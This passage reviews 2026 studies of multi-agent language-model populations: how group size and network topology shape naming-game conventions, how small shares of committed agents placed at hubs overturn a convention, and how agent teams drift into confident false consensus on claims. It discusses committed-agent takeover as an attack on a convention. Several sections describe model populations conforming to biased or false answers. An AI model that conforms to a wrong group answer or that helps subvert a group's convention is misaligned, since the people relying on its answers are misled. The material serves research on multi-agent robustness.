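Querying a language model for every choice is impractical in large groups. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) instead measured each model's responses in advance. With two words to choose from and a memory of five interactions, an agent can have only 1,365 different histories. The researchers presented every history to Llama 3.1, OpenAI's GPT-4o, Alibaba's QwQ-32B and Microsoft's Phi-4, and recorded the probability of each word. Simulated agents then chose words according to these probabilities. The results closely matched simulations that queried the models directly.

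They used eleven word pairs from a benchmark for social stereotypes, such as "she" and "he" or "young" and "old". The table shows how group size affected GPT-4o agents choosing between "African" and "White". The last column treats each run as a win or a loss for "African".

| Agents | Runs that settled on "African" | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60% | 49 points |
| 10 | 72% | 45 points |
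| 100 | 98% | 14 points |
| 1,000 | about 100% | about 0 |

Every group in the table reached unanimity, so within-group spread was zero at all four sizes. Outcome variance fell almost to zero as the groups grew.

Tanaka explains the pattern with a model in which agents learn from one another's messages. In a group of n agents, a single message changes the average opinion in proportion to 1/n, so luck matters less in a larger group, while a bias pushes all the messages in the same direction. The logarithm of the odds that the favoured word wins is therefore proportional to n. If the word wins 60% of runs with 10 agents, it should win about 98% with 100. The GPT-4o groups became predictable more slowly than the model predicts, and the same change required an increase from 3 agents to 100.

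The group size at which the winner became certain ranged from 2 agents, for Llama choosing between "short" and "tall", to about 10,000, for QwQ choosing between "Black" and "White". A small pilot can therefore be misleading about a large deployment, and can even point to the wrong winner. For example, single Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more favoured "gay". Results also don't carry over between models. Single agents of all four models had nearly the same preferences between "her" and "his", but QwQ and Phi-4 groups favoured "her", while GPT-4o and Llama groups favoured "his".

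### Four topologies

In those simulations, any agent could meet any other. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, placed groups of 1,000 to 100,000 agents with the same response policies on four kinds of network. At each step, the two agents at the ends of a randomly chosen link played the game. Each combination of model, word pair, network and group size had 1,000 runs, or 300 for the largest groups.

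| Network | Links per agent | Mean degree, 10,000 agents |
|---|---|---|
| complete | everyone else | 9,999 |
| heavy-tailed | 4 to 100, power law with exponent 2.5 | 8.6 |
| near-equal | mostly 4 or 5, power law with exponent 5 | 4.8 |
| four-link | exactly 4, to random partners | 4 |

For GPT-4o, QwQ and Phi-4, consensus was fastest in the complete network and slowest in the four-link network. With 10,000 QwQ agents, the four-link network took 1.3 to 12.2 times as long as the complete one, depending on the word pair. Giving each agent 16 random links cut the maximum to 1.8 times, so an operator can get most of the complete network's speed with a tiny fraction of its links. With Llama, however, three word pairs showed the opposite order, with the complete network slowest, and three others showed no measurable effect of topology.

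In the heavy-tailed network, the best-connected agents took part in about 13 times as many interactions per round as the least-connected ones, but they typically reached a given rate of successful matches only about 1.5 times as fast. The extra interactions gave them a small head start because an agent can't match often while its neighbours still disagree with one another.

### When lasting neighbours help

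Llama agents in complete networks of 1,000 or more never reached consensus on two word pairs. Flint and colleagues explained this with a stability analysis of very large groups. For "less" and "more", agreement on either word is unstable, so small departures from it grow and the group returns to a mixture. For "young" and "old", agreement on one word is unstable, and agreement on the other is on the border between stable and unstable.

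For "young" and "old", the network made consensus reliable only where agents had nearly equal degrees. Every run reached consensus in the near-equal-degree and four-link networks, even with 100,000 agents. In the heavy-tailed network, 7% of runs reached consensus with 1,000 agents and none did with more.

In the sparse networks, unlike the complete one, agents have few partners and keep meeting the same ones. To separate these effects, Passaro and colleagues reshuffled all the links before every interaction. Each agent kept its degree but lost its lasting neighbours, so agents' memories could not become correlated through repeated contact. Neither word pair then reached consensus in any run, on either the near-equal or the four-link network. A low degree was therefore not enough for consensus without repeated meetings between the same neighbours.

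However, lasting neighbours usually slow consensus. For the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached consensus, reshuffling neighbours typically shortened the time needed by 14%, and by 45% for the ten slowest. A plausible explanation for both results is that agents with lasting neighbours form stable local agreements. These delay consensus when neighbouring parts of the network favour different words, but they can also preserve an agreement that would dissolve if all the agents mixed. This protection is not general, since agents choosing between "less" and "more" reached consensus only in four-link networks of 1,000 agents, and only in 10% of runs.

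Local agreements can also last long enough to leave a group divided. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026), in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, ran the naming game 432 times with groups of 16 agents running Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which chose among ten letters. They compared four "decentralised" networks with four "centralised" ones. Every agent had three links, so even the centralised networks had no hubs. The centralised networks differed in having tighter clusters and longer paths between distant agents.

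When agents remembered their last ten interactions, the centralised networks settled after about 190 interactions, compared with 615 in the decentralised ones, but they were more fragmented, with more letters still in use. Pairs of agents nonetheless matched slightly more often in the centralised networks, 89% of the time against 85%, so an operator who monitored only the success of individual exchanges would have preferred the more fragmented networks.

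The difference in speed depended on memory. When agents remembered only two interactions, the centralised networks were slower, taking 926 interactions against 419, and were again more fragmented. Longer memory increased fragmentation in both types of network. These results describe the spread within each group and do not show whether the same letters survive from run to run. Fragmentation was much rarer in the study by Passaro and colleagues, perhaps because their random networks contain few tight clusters and their agents had only two words to choose from.

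### Which word wins

Passaro and colleagues found that in 40 of the 42 combinations that always reached consensus, the same word won most runs on every network, at every group size and under both rules for pairing agents. Model bias therefore usually determines which word wins, and topology mainly affects how long consensus takes. In the voter model, whose agents have no bias, chance determines the winner even in very large groups.

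The two exceptions both involved GPT-4o. The table shows its choice between "she" and "he".

| Agents | "She" wins, complete network | Standard deviation between runs | "She" wins, four-link network | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 95% | 22 points | 29% | 45 points |
| 10,000 | 100% | 0 | 5% | 22 points |
| 100,000 | 100% | 0 | 0% | 0 |

With 1,000 agents, the sparse network doubles the standard deviation. With 100,000, outcome variance is zero on both networks, but they produce opposite results. Repeating the test on the complete network would only have made an operator more confident in the wrong prediction for the sparse one. The results also reversed in the other exception, where "tall" won at least 99.5% of runs in the complete network, while "short" won at least 94.5% in the four-link network and between 54% and 88% in the near-equal one. The reversals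 became more reliable as groups grew, so chance in small groups can't explain them.

Low outcome variance also does not prevent a population from adopting a bad convention. These games have no correct word, but if a model's bias favoured a harmful convention, a large population would adopt it in nearly every run.

These simulations use models from 2024 and early 2025, which had to answer without reasoning first. Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is the Influencer?*, queried newer models directly, in groups that combined twelve agents of a larger model with twelve of a smaller one from the same family. The larger model's agents started with memories full of one meaningless label, and the smaller model's agents started with memories full of another. The larger model's label won in 67% of runs for the GPT-5 and Gemma 4 families, 81% for Claude 5 and 83% for Qwen 3.5.

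Minegishi and colleagues trace this advantage to how models respond to their memories. Larger models repeat the most common label in their memory more often than its share of that memory would suggest, so conflicting messages change their output less. This resembles the effect of stubbornness in the DeGroot model. In a system that mixes larger and smaller models, a network diagram may therefore miss a large source of unequal influence. The outcome also remained uncertain, since a label that wins 67% of runs has a standard deviation of 47 percentage points across runs.

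### Overturning a convention

These groups usually lock in to a convention in the looser sense, meaning that enough committed agents can overturn it. The critical mass is the smallest fraction of committed agents that overturns an established convention in at least half of runs. To measure it, Passaro and colleagues filled the memories of 10,000 agents with the same word, then replaced some of the agents with committed ones that always used the other word. They placed the committed agents in the best-connected positions, the least-connected positions or random positions.

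On the heavy-tailed network, the median critical mass was about 3% at the hubs, 16% at random positions and 35% at the least-connected positions. The order was the same for every model and word pair, apart from ties. In the voter model, an agent's chance of winning is proportional to its degree, and a similar rule seems to apply here. The last column of the table, calculated from the degree distributions, gives the committed agents' share of all link ends. (Each link has two ends, so an agent's degree is the number of ends it holds.)

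| Network | Position of committed agents | Median critical mass | Share of link ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| heavy-tailed | best connected | 2.6% | 16% |
| heavy-tailed | random | 16.0% | 16% |
| heavy-tailed | least connected | 34.9% | 17% |
| near-equal | best connected | 6.4% | 13% |
| near-equal | random | 12.8% | 13% |
| near-equal | least connected | 15.4% | 13% |

On each network, the convention typically fell when committed agents held about the same share of link ends, wherever those agents were in the network. Every link was equally likely to be used, so this was also their share of places in the conversations. An operator assessing this kind of attack should therefore count the conversations an attacker could join as well as the agents it could control. The match in shares of link ends applies to medians. The mean critical masses on the heavy-tailed network were 9%, 21% and 37%,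 and a few conventions fell only when nearly every agent was committed.

Tests on complete networks can overstate how secure a convention is. When the committed agents were placed at random, the median critical mass for displacing Phi-4's preferred words was 29% in the complete network but only 13% in the four-link network. For GPT-4o, the figures were 17% and 12%. Llama again showed the opposite pattern, with 24% in the complete network and 31% in the four-link network. There was no clear trend for QwQ's preferred words.

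The choice of words can affect the outcome more than the network does. When 10,000 QwQ agents chose between "young" and "old" in a complete network, the critical mass of committed agents needed to overturn the convention was 99% in one direction and 0.3% in the other. Llama populations that started in agreement on "her" or "short" abandoned the word even with no committed agents. In six of the nine other word pairs tested with Llama, 1 to 32 committed agents out of 10,000 were enough to displace the less favoured word.

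A two-word game also leaves out some ways to attack a convention. In *Indirect tipping*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) used larger sets of words and found that committed agents who could not establish a convention directly could sometimes do so by first moving the population to a third one. Such routes were uncommon, but they mean that a population that resists one rival word may not resist others. On factual questions, committed agents may fragment a population instead of converting it.

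### How people compare

Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) ran a similar test in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, with ten groups of 20 people who earned money for agreeing on a name. Once a group had a convention, confederates began to promote another. The tipping point was about 25% of the group. In the language-model groups of Flint Ashery and colleagues, the critical mass ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and the word, so the human figure is a poor guide to any particular AI system. Centola and colleagues also let everyone in a group interact with everyone else, so they could not tell whether fewer confederates would have been enough at the hubs of a network.

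An earlier human experiment by Centola and Baronchelli varied the network. People reached a shared convention when anyone could meet anyone, but not in random networks where each person had four neighbours. Simulated language-model agents nearly always reached consensus on random networks of this kind, but they chose between only two words and had up to 100,000 rounds to agree, far more than any group of people could play.

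## Factual beliefs in populations of language-model agents

When agents discuss whether a claim is true, the whole population can agree and be wrong, unlike in the naming game, where neither word is more correct than the other. Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, argues that the choice of network hardly affects the outcome of such a discussion. The evidence is strong for the average belief of large populations, but it has little bearing on how much repeated runs differ.

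### A measured update rule

Dhayalkar tested eight small open models, with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. Each exchange began with a transcript in which the model had apparently stated its credence, or degree of belief, in a claim such as "Bats are blind". The model then read another participant's credence and gave an updated one. Dhayalkar calculated the update from the probability the model assigned to each possible number, so random sampling added no noise. The 45 claims were 15 facts, 15 popular myths and 15 open questions. With seven starting credences, seven peer credences, four wordings of the peer's message and control trials without a peer, there were 73,080 exchanges.

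The strength of the peer's influence is:

weight on the peer = (new credence - old credence) / (peer's credence - old credence)

If an agent with an opinion of 0.20 hears a peer's opinion of 0.80 and moves to 0.50, it gives the peer's opinion a weight of 0.5. In the DeGroot model, agents average the opinions they hear, so the weight always lies between 0 and 1 and the new opinion stays between the two original ones. The model therefore cannot produce a move to 0.90, which overshoots the peer with a weight of about 1.17, or to 0.10, which moves away from the peer with a weight of about -0.17.

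Drift is a model's systematic tendency to move its answer in one direction at each exchange, whatever its peers say. Dhayalkar measured it as the change in two agents' average credence after each has heard the other. This change would be zero if the agents averaged their credences equally.

| Model | Updates outside the range | Updates away from the peer | Drift, true claims | Drift, false claims | Large simulated groups on false claims |
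|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 68% | 22% | +0.229 | +0.248 | believe |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 47% | 19% | +0.100 | +0.096 | believe |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 22% | 8% | +0.003 | -0.070 | reject |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 38% | 22% | +0.069 | -0.025 | mostly believe |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34% | 13% | +0.102 | -0.015 | mostly believe |
| Gemma 2 9B | 38% | 24% | +0.107 | -0.040 | reject |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41% | 14% | +0.187 | -0.088 | reject |
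| Mistral 7B | 35% | 5% | +0.050 | -0.084 | reject |

The second column somewhat overstates the effect of peers. In one-seventh of the pairs, the two credences were equal, so any change fell outside their range. Models also changed their answers in the control trials, and most of the moves outside the range went in the same direction as those changes. Moves outside the range in the opposite direction make up 4% to 38% of updates, depending on the model. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) also finds that some model families stay within the range of the initial opinions while others leave it.

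### How a small drift fixes the end state

Suppose each round of exchanges raises the average credence by a constant b. After T rounds, the average is its starting value plus b × T, up to a maximum of 1. With b = 0.03, a population that starts at 0.3 reaches certainty after 24 rounds, and one that starts at 0.7 reaches it after 10. Both become certain even if the claim is false, and a more sceptical start only delays this. Topology makes no difference in this example because every agent drifts by the same amount, whatever its position in the network.

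Querying a model for 10,000 agents would cost too much, so Dhayalkar fitted an update rule to the measurements and simulated it for 30 rounds on 27 small-world, random and heavy-tailed networks. Each agent heard from one random neighbour per round. For the two smallest models, the starting average had no effect on the final one. For four of the others, between 17% and 49% of a difference in starting averages remained in the final averages.

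Drift is evidently not constant. With a constant drift of -0.070 per exchange, the 3B model's populations would have completely rejected every false claim within about ten rounds, but their starting beliefs still affected the result after 30. The 7B Qwen model and Gemma 3 had slightly negative drift on false claims, but 83% and 88% of their simulated populations came to believe them. The drift figures average over 15 false claims, but the simulations used only two (that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon, and that humans use 10% of their brains). Drift can also change direction as an agent's credence changes.

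It is more realistic to assume that each round closes a fixed share of the gap between the population's average and a level at which the model would settle. If that share is 10%, only 4% of any difference between two starting averages remains after 30 rounds. The 17% to 49% that remained in the four intermediate models would correspond to a share of roughly 2% to 6% per round, a bias small enough to overlook easily in a single exchange.

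The effect of wording compounds in the same way. The 3B model's populations ended at an average credence of 0.30 when peers sounded certain and 0.61 when peers stated the same numbers hesitantly.

### Why connectivity did not predict the average

Dhayalkar summarised each network by its mean degree and its algebraic connectivity, which is zero if the network is split into disconnected parts and higher when its parts are better linked. For all eight models, these two measures alone explained none of the variation in the final average. The starting average and the share of committed agents explained up to 23%.

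Dhayalkar also ran 640 groups of 12 real agents for eight rounds on complete, ring, star and small-world networks. For every model, the fitted rule predicted the agents' next moves better than DeGroot averaging did. Changing the topology shifted final belief in false claims by at most 0.11 for any one model, while changing the model shifted it by up to 0.82. For example, groups running Llama ended at 0.14 and groups running Gemma 3 at 0.79. For an operator who wants to avoid false consensus, the choice of model therefore matters more than the choice of network.

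However, the DeGroot model also predicts that connectivity will not affect the final average. In that model, connectivity affects how fast agents agree, and influence weights determine the belief they agree on. If starting beliefs are unrelated to network position, the expected final belief is the same in every network. The lack of a connectivity effect is therefore consistent with averaging. The evidence against averaging is the drift and the weak effect of the starting beliefs.

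Under averaging, hubs mainly affect outcome variance, and neither of Dhayalkar's measures reflects how unequal the degrees are. The simulations also left little variance to explain. By the formula for influence weights, the final average in a typical heavy-tailed network of 10,000 agents varies about as much as the average of 4,000 equally weighted opinions. If starting credences had a standard deviation of 0.2, chance would move the final average by only about 0.003. Flint and colleagues likewise found that the outcome of a naming game became nearly certain in large groups. Dhayalkar also ran each combination of network, starting average, share of committed agents and claim only once, so the study's "outcome variance" is variation between settings, not between repeated runs of one system.

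The groups of 12 are better suited to detecting an effect of hubs. If these agents averaged opinions, the final belief would vary as much as the mean of 3.7 independent opinions in a star and 12 in a ring, giving standard deviations of about 0.10 and 0.06. But each combination of model, claim and topology had only five seeds, and Dhayalkar compares their average beliefs, which cannot show a difference in variance.

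Drift can reduce outcome variance. If only a fifth of any initial difference survives, the star network's standard deviation falls from 0.10 to 0.02. Dhayalkar's results therefore show a systematic error, in which nearly every run ends at the same false belief. Adding agents of the same model would not correct it. Dhayalkar suggests testing a model's drift on known false claims before using it in a group. This test would miss high outcome variance, which is a different failure.

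*Belief Coevolution in a Social Network* supports Dhayalkar's result with 1,280 simulations of agents discussing 20 medical statements. The network structure changed how individual agents revised their beliefs but had little effect on the population's consensus. Adding specialist models, by contrast, more than doubled the shift in consensus. The study compared only two network structures.

### Groups that end on one side

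Runs differed much more in the experiment by Fadel and colleagues, where 25 agents discussed contested political questions. In 53 of 108 group runs, every agent that took a stance ended on the same side. This happened in 21 of 36 runs on the complete network, 20 of 36 on a block network (two dense communities with few links between them) and 12 of 36 on a small-world network.

Simple averaging cannot explain these results. The starting stances were balanced, so averaging would have left the groups near neutral, but the agents' mean distance from neutral rose from 0.70 to 0.78. In control runs where each agent read only its own earlier replies, this distance fell to 0.60. The control agents still lost 44% of their initial variance, compared with 70% to 86% in the groups, so the model reduced disagreement somewhat even without discussion.

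The evidence for an effect of topology is suggestive, but Fadel and colleagues do not claim one. Agents in the block network had about as many neighbours as those in the small-world network, between 6 and 7 on average, yet their results were closer to those of the complete network, so link density alone does not explain the pattern. The only statistically clear difference in final variance was between the complete and small-world networks, and it lost its significance when the researchers used agents' declared stances instead of a separate model's reading of their arguments.

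Each run fell into one of five classes, from unanimity to no more loss of variance than in the control run. All three seeds ended in the same class in only 8 of the 36 combinations of model, topic and network. If runs had fallen into the classes at random at their overall rates, this would have happened in two or three combinations. The combination therefore had some influence on the class, but one run was a poor predictor of another. Part of the variation between runs came from the set-up, because each seed also changed the agents' starting stances and, in two of the networks, the links. The classes do not record which side won, so these counts cannot establish an all-or-nothing outcome in which groups end on opposite sides in different runs.

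### Topology predicts the speed of agreement

The clearest effect of topology is on speed. In *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026) had 20 Google Gemini 2.0 Flash agents discuss topics such as Bitcoin and veganism for 80 rounds. The prompts specified how much weight agents should give their own previous opinion, and a separate model scored each message from "against" to "for".

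In the DeGroot model, disagreement eventually halves every ln 2 / (-ln λ) rounds, where λ is the second-largest eigenvalue, in absolute value, of the attention-weight matrix. For 20 agents that each give 80% of their attention to themselves, this is about 3 rounds in a complete network and 70 in a ring. The measured halving times closely matched the formula across 110 experiments.

The same model correctly predicted whether the agents would agree on "for", "neutral" or "against" only 32% of the time, no better than guessing. The topic mattered more than the starting opinions. Groups that began mostly in favour of Bitcoin could turn against it, while groups that began against it tended to stay against it. Groups discussing veganism showed the opposite bias.

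An operator can therefore use the network to estimate how many rounds a discussion needs, though the estimate's accuracy may depend on explicit instructions in the prompts. When Yazici and colleagues removed the numerical self-weights from the prompts, the final disagreement doubled. If the operator stops the discussion early, the speed of convergence also affects the answer, because a ring still has most of its initial disagreement when a complete network has settled.

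### A test for real averaging

Yang (2026), in *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?*, offers a way to tell whether a group has averaged its members' opinions or simply returned to the model's own view. The test starts groups at different average opinions and compares where they finish:

final average = (1 - κ) × starting average + κ × model's own answer

If κ is 0, the group averages its members' starting opinions, so a starting average one point higher gives a final average one point higher. If κ is 1, the starting opinions have no effect and the group ends at the model's own answer. Groups of Claude Opus 4.8 agents started with an average belief of about 48 out of 100 that the Earth is flat. The model's own answer was about 2, so κ = 1 predicts a change of -46. The measured change was -46.2.

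Groups running each of the four models in this test averaged their opinions on debatable claims, such as the value of remote work. The models differed on settled facts. Groups running Claude or OpenAI's GPT-5.5 abandoned the claim that the Earth is flat, those running DeepSeek V4 Pro moved part of the way toward rejecting it, and those running Gemini 3.5 Flash kept their starting average.

Averaging is not always desirable. Each model answers about 71% when asked on its own how much of the Earth's surface is covered by water. Groups running Alibaba's Qwen3.7 Max ended at this figure whether they started at 15% or 90%. DeepSeek and Gemini groups stayed near their starting averages, so they could keep an error that a single agent would have avoided. Influence weights should matter a great deal in these groups, because a hub's error will remain in the final answer, whereas the Qwen groups would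 remove it by returning to the model's own answer.

The dispute over topology therefore depends partly on the model and the question. *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026), which used a neutral topic to limit the effect of prior knowledge, found that averaging models described small groups well. *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (2026) notes that such findings conflict with those of Yazici and colleagues. The length of the discussion may explain some of this. If the model's bias removes 2% of the remaining difference in each round, 92% of the starting difference is left after 4 rounds but only 20% after 80. Yang's groups had only a few rounds, so they could have appeared to be averaging even if the model had a small bias.

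### One neighbour or many

Dhayalkar's agents heard one number at a time. Yang found that how agents respond to a single number can poorly predict how they behave in discussions where they read several arguments at once. DeepSeek responded most strongly to a single neighbour, moving 43% of the way towards it, while Claude moved 15% and GPT-5.5 18%. But in written discussions among six agents, the Claude and GPT-5.5 groups reached agreement and the DeepSeek groups stayed divided. Across 16 models, those that responded more strongly to a group of arguments tended to have a smaller final spread (a correlation of -0.70). Dhayalkar's check against real groups does not address this problem, because those agents also heard one neighbour at a time.

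Topology can also affect outcomes through the number of neighbours each agent has, an effect that one-to-one exchanges would not reveal. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (Baumann and Starnini, 2026) simulated political posts spreading among 1,000 agents running a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. Agents almost never shared a post when 2 of their 10 contacts had shared it, but they shared it 20% to 94% of the time, depending on the post, when 20 of their 100 contacts had.

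Agents with many contacts were easier to persuade to share a post than they would be if every agent needed the same fraction of its contacts to share first. Agents with 20 contacts became more likely than not to share a post once about 6 or 7 contacts had, and agents with 152 contacts once about 12 to 18 had. Posts generally needed fewer initial sharers to reach half the population in heavy-tailed networks than in random ones of similar density. Predictions that ignored the number of contacts became less accurate as that number varied more between agents. These agents chose whether to share a post and did not judge whether it was true, but the results are enough to reject a general claim that topology does not matter. Passaro and colleagues found that the network changed which convention won for a few word pairs.

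### Why committed agents fragment these groups

Dhayalkar also added committed agents that always held a credence of 0.95 in the claim, even when it was false. Raising their share from zero to 10% moved the final average by at most 0.15. But the share of runs that reached consensus fell from 91% to 17% for the 3B Qwen model and from 100% to zero for Llama. In the naming game, by contrast, committed agents can take over a whole population.

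Drift toward the model's own settling point explains much of the contrast with the naming game. Suppose that in each round a free agent closes 30% of the gap to the agent it hears and 10% of the gap to a settling point of 0.10. If a tenth of the population is committed to 0.95, the free agents level off at an average of about 0.30. Without the drift, they would eventually reach 0.95.

The measure of consensus may exaggerate the fragmentation. Dhayalkar counted a run as a consensus if the standard deviation of credences was below 0.12. If the standard deviation includes the committed agents, a population with 10% committed agents fails the test whenever the free agents settle below 0.55, even if they agree perfectly. Consistent with this, the consensus rate fell least for the 7B Qwen model (from 91% to 70%) and Gemma 3 (from 100% to 83%), whose populations tended to end at high credences anyway.

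The naming game works differently because it rewards agents for matching, and they remember their recent successes. Each match makes the matched word more attractive, so agreement on either word can sustain itself. Once committed agents have pushed the population far enough toward their word, the free agents complete the change themselves. The size of the minority also matters, and Dhayalkar's largest share, 10%, is below the median critical mass of 16% that Passaro and colleagues found for random positions in a heavy-tailed network.

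De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, work out when a group has two stable states. They tested nine models on 100 pairs of opinions, in groups where each agent saw everyone else's current choice. The probability of choosing opinion A followed one curve:

probability of A = ½ × [1 + tanh(β(m + h))]

Here m is A's lead (the share of agents that support A minus the share that support B), β is the strength of conformity, and h is the model's bias towards A. Two stable states exist only if β is above 1 and the bias is small enough. At β = 2, the limit on h is about 0.27, so only one stable state remains if the bias has the same effect as a lead of more than 27 points.

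In experiments with 50 agents running Google's Gemma 3 27B, 35 committed agents changed the group's position on a question about gender and biological sex, and the change lasted after the researchers removed them. On renewable energy, the group returned to its original position after the researchers removed the committed agents, even when there had been 225 of them.

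## Small teams of language-model agents that deliberate

Researchers have also studied much smaller teams, often of three to seven agents, whose members read one another's answers, revise their own and settle on a joint answer. Chance should matter more in these teams than in large populations, as it did in Flint and colleagues' smallest naming games. But most of the researchers aimed to measure average accuracy, and few report how much results vary between runs.

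### Five topologies with the same agents

In *Collective Intelligence or Collective Error?*, Das and Roy (2026) compared complete, ring, star, hierarchical and sparse networks. Their standard team had four agents. Each agent first answered questions in school mathematics and general knowledge on its own, and then the agents exchanged answers for three rounds. Das and Roy kept the agents, their first answers, the questions and the number of rounds the same for every topology.

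Accuracy rose in all five networks. It rose most in the complete and hierarchical ones and more gradually in the ring and sparse ones, but the uncertainty ranges overlapped substantially. Using only four agents also limits how much topology can matter, since a complete network of four has six links, a ring has four and a star has three. Even with the number of rounds fixed, the number of messages differs between networks. If every link carries an answer each way in each round, the agents read 36 answers in the complete network and 18 in the star, so link density could explain part of the difference in accuracy gains.

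Das and Roy measure influence concentration as the most influential agent's share of all influence, which is 25% in a team of four equals. Accuracy changes spanned a wider range in runs where influence was more concentrated. They show this range in a scatter plot without giving a standard deviation, but another of their experiments indicates its size. In that experiment, they gave some agents more influence than others and compared each agent's influence with its accuracy when working alone.

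| Who had more influence | Largest agent's share | Correlation of influence with accuracy | Accuracy change, general knowledge | Accuracy change, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nobody, by design | 35% | +0.18 | +2.0 points | +0.5 points |
| the more accurate agents | 68% | +0.58 | +5.0 points | +3.5 points |
| agents chosen regardless of accuracy | 55% | +0.04 | -1.9 points | -1.1 points |
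| the less accurate agents | 74% | -0.51 | -5.4 points | -2.8 points |

If an operator concentrates influence without knowing which agents are accurate, and the result is equally likely to match the second or the fourth row, the expected change on general knowledge is -0.2 points, with a standard deviation of 5.2 points. These figures are averages over many questions, so results on a single question will vary much more. Becker and colleagues found that outcomes in human star networks depended on luck in the same way.

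An agent's influence depends on its status as well as its links. When Das and Roy varied a source's status but kept its evidence the same, agents accepted weak, incorrect evidence 16% of the time from a low-status source and 42% of the time from a high-status one. For strong, correct evidence, the figures were 80% and 87%. An agent with a senior title may therefore act as a hub even in a complete network, mostly when its evidence is weak and incorrect.

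### Seven agents checking facts

Han, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, had teams of seven agents judge 448 claims that the fact-checking site Snopes investigated in the first half of 2025. The agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o, or Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. In the star network, six agents reported to a hub, which decided once for the team. In the hierarchy, four agents reported to two intermediate agents, which reported to a root. In the other networks, which ranged from a ring with two neighbours per agent to a complete network with six, the agents exchanged judgments until they were unanimous or had completed ten rounds.

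In each round, every agent gave an answer (1 for "false", 0 for "true"), a confidence between 0 and 1, and a short justification. A formula then combined the answers:

score = [α × c × a + (1-α) × (sum of cj × aj)] / [α × c + (1-α) × (sum of cj)]

Here a and c are the agent's own answer and confidence, aj and cj are those of neighbour j, and α is the weight on the agent's own view. The system recorded the agent's answer as "false" if the score was at least 0.5 and as "true" otherwise.

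Han and colleagues chose the formula, the value of α and the cut-off of 0.5. They told the models in the prompt that the system would compute the final state, and the models supplied only the answers, confidences and justifications. The results therefore don't measure how much weight language models give their own views when nobody prescribes it.

The formula also complicates comparisons between networks, because adding links at a fixed α makes agents less self-reliant. The factor 1-α applies to each neighbour separately, so at α = 0.75 an agent's own answer counts as much as those of three equally confident neighbours. That is 60% of the total weight if the agent has two neighbours, but only 33% if it has six. If all agents are equally confident, an agent's two neighbours in the sparse ring can never outvote it, while five of its six neighbours in the complete network can.

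At α = 1 the formula gives the neighbours no weight, but the models have still read their neighbours' reports before answering. Teams agreed fastest at this setting, for every model and every number of neighbours, so much of the conformity must have come from the models themselves. In Han and colleagues' figures, consensus was slower at lower α, although they write that lowering α can speed it up.

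### How much depends on the hub

In the star network, the accuracy of a GPT-4o hub rose from 69% at α = 0 to 82% at α = 0.75, then fell to 77% at α = 1. At α = 0 the hub's own answer has no weight, so its decision is a confidence-weighted vote of the six outer agents, which were right 65% of the time. Six independent agents of that accuracy would reach a correct majority about 76% of the time, if ties are settled by a coin flip. The hub's lower accuracy of 69% suggests that the agents' errors were correlated, as Li and Hai found for copies of one model.

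The rise to 82% is harder to interpret. The outer agents' accuracy also rose, from 65% to 77%, even though they answered without seeing any other report and α did not affect their answers. Something else apparently differed between the settings, so the hub's improvement may not be due to the weight on its own view.

A separate test changed the hub's model. One branch of the team ran the same model as the hub, and the other ran a different one. The team was right on 82% of claims with GPT-4o at the hub and GPT-3.5 in the opposite branch, and on 77% with the two models swapped. With Llama, it was right on 80% with the 70-billion-parameter version at the hub and on 76% with the 8-billion-parameter version there. If the branches were the same size, each swap left the mix of outer agents unchanged, so the drop in accuracy comes from the hub alone. The five-point drop from swapping GPT-4o and GPT-3.5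 is close to the six-point gap between the two models when each works alone.

Han and colleagues conclude that diverse outer agents do not reliably compensate for a weak hub. But the GPT-3.5 hub's 77% was well above the 64% that GPT-3.5 achieves alone. Hubs also agreed with the branch running their own model 7 to 13 points more often than with the other branch, and Han and colleagues suggest that hubs are more receptive to reasoning like their own. Copies of one model would tend to agree anyway, so this comparison cannot show whether the branch influenced the hub or the two shared the same habits.

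### Confident wrong consensus

Among the networks without a hub, those with more links reached agreement faster and were usually somewhat more accurate. With GPT-4o and α = 0.75, accuracy rose from 79% in the sparse ring to 85% in the complete network, and the time to consensus fell from 5.1 to 3.4 rounds. However, Han and colleagues found that agents made more high-confidence errors when networks were denser and α was lower.

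They describe one such failure in a complete network, where seven agents considered the false claim that spiders run toward people for protection when they sense danger. At first, four agents rejected the claim and three accepted it, with confidences between 0.55 and 0.63. After three rounds, all seven accepted it, with confidences between 0.71 and 0.80. The agents had come to favour the idea that a spider might run to a person as the nearest cover.

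The formula cannot explain this reversal. Applying it to the agents' first answers would have left every answer unchanged at α = 0.75 or 1, and moved the whole team to the right answer at every lower value tested. The models must have changed their own judgments after reading one another's arguments.

*Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) measured how often debate ends in a unanimous wrong answer. The study tested three small open-weight models, each in a complete network of three identical agents. In the control, the same agents reconsidered each question for the same number of rounds without seeing one another's answers. For two of the models, debate was about one percentage point more accurate after three rounds than a majority vote of the first answers, and the gain for the third was inconclusive. Unanimous wrong answers were 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more common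 after debate than in the control.

When the debates were extended to twelve rounds, the agents ended in unanimity on 94% to 99% of the questions on which they had initially disagreed, compared with about 36% in the control. After the twelve rounds, the three agents amounted to only 1.02 to 1.07 effective opinions, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.90 to 0.97 between their scores. The control agents amounted to 1.70 to 2.10.

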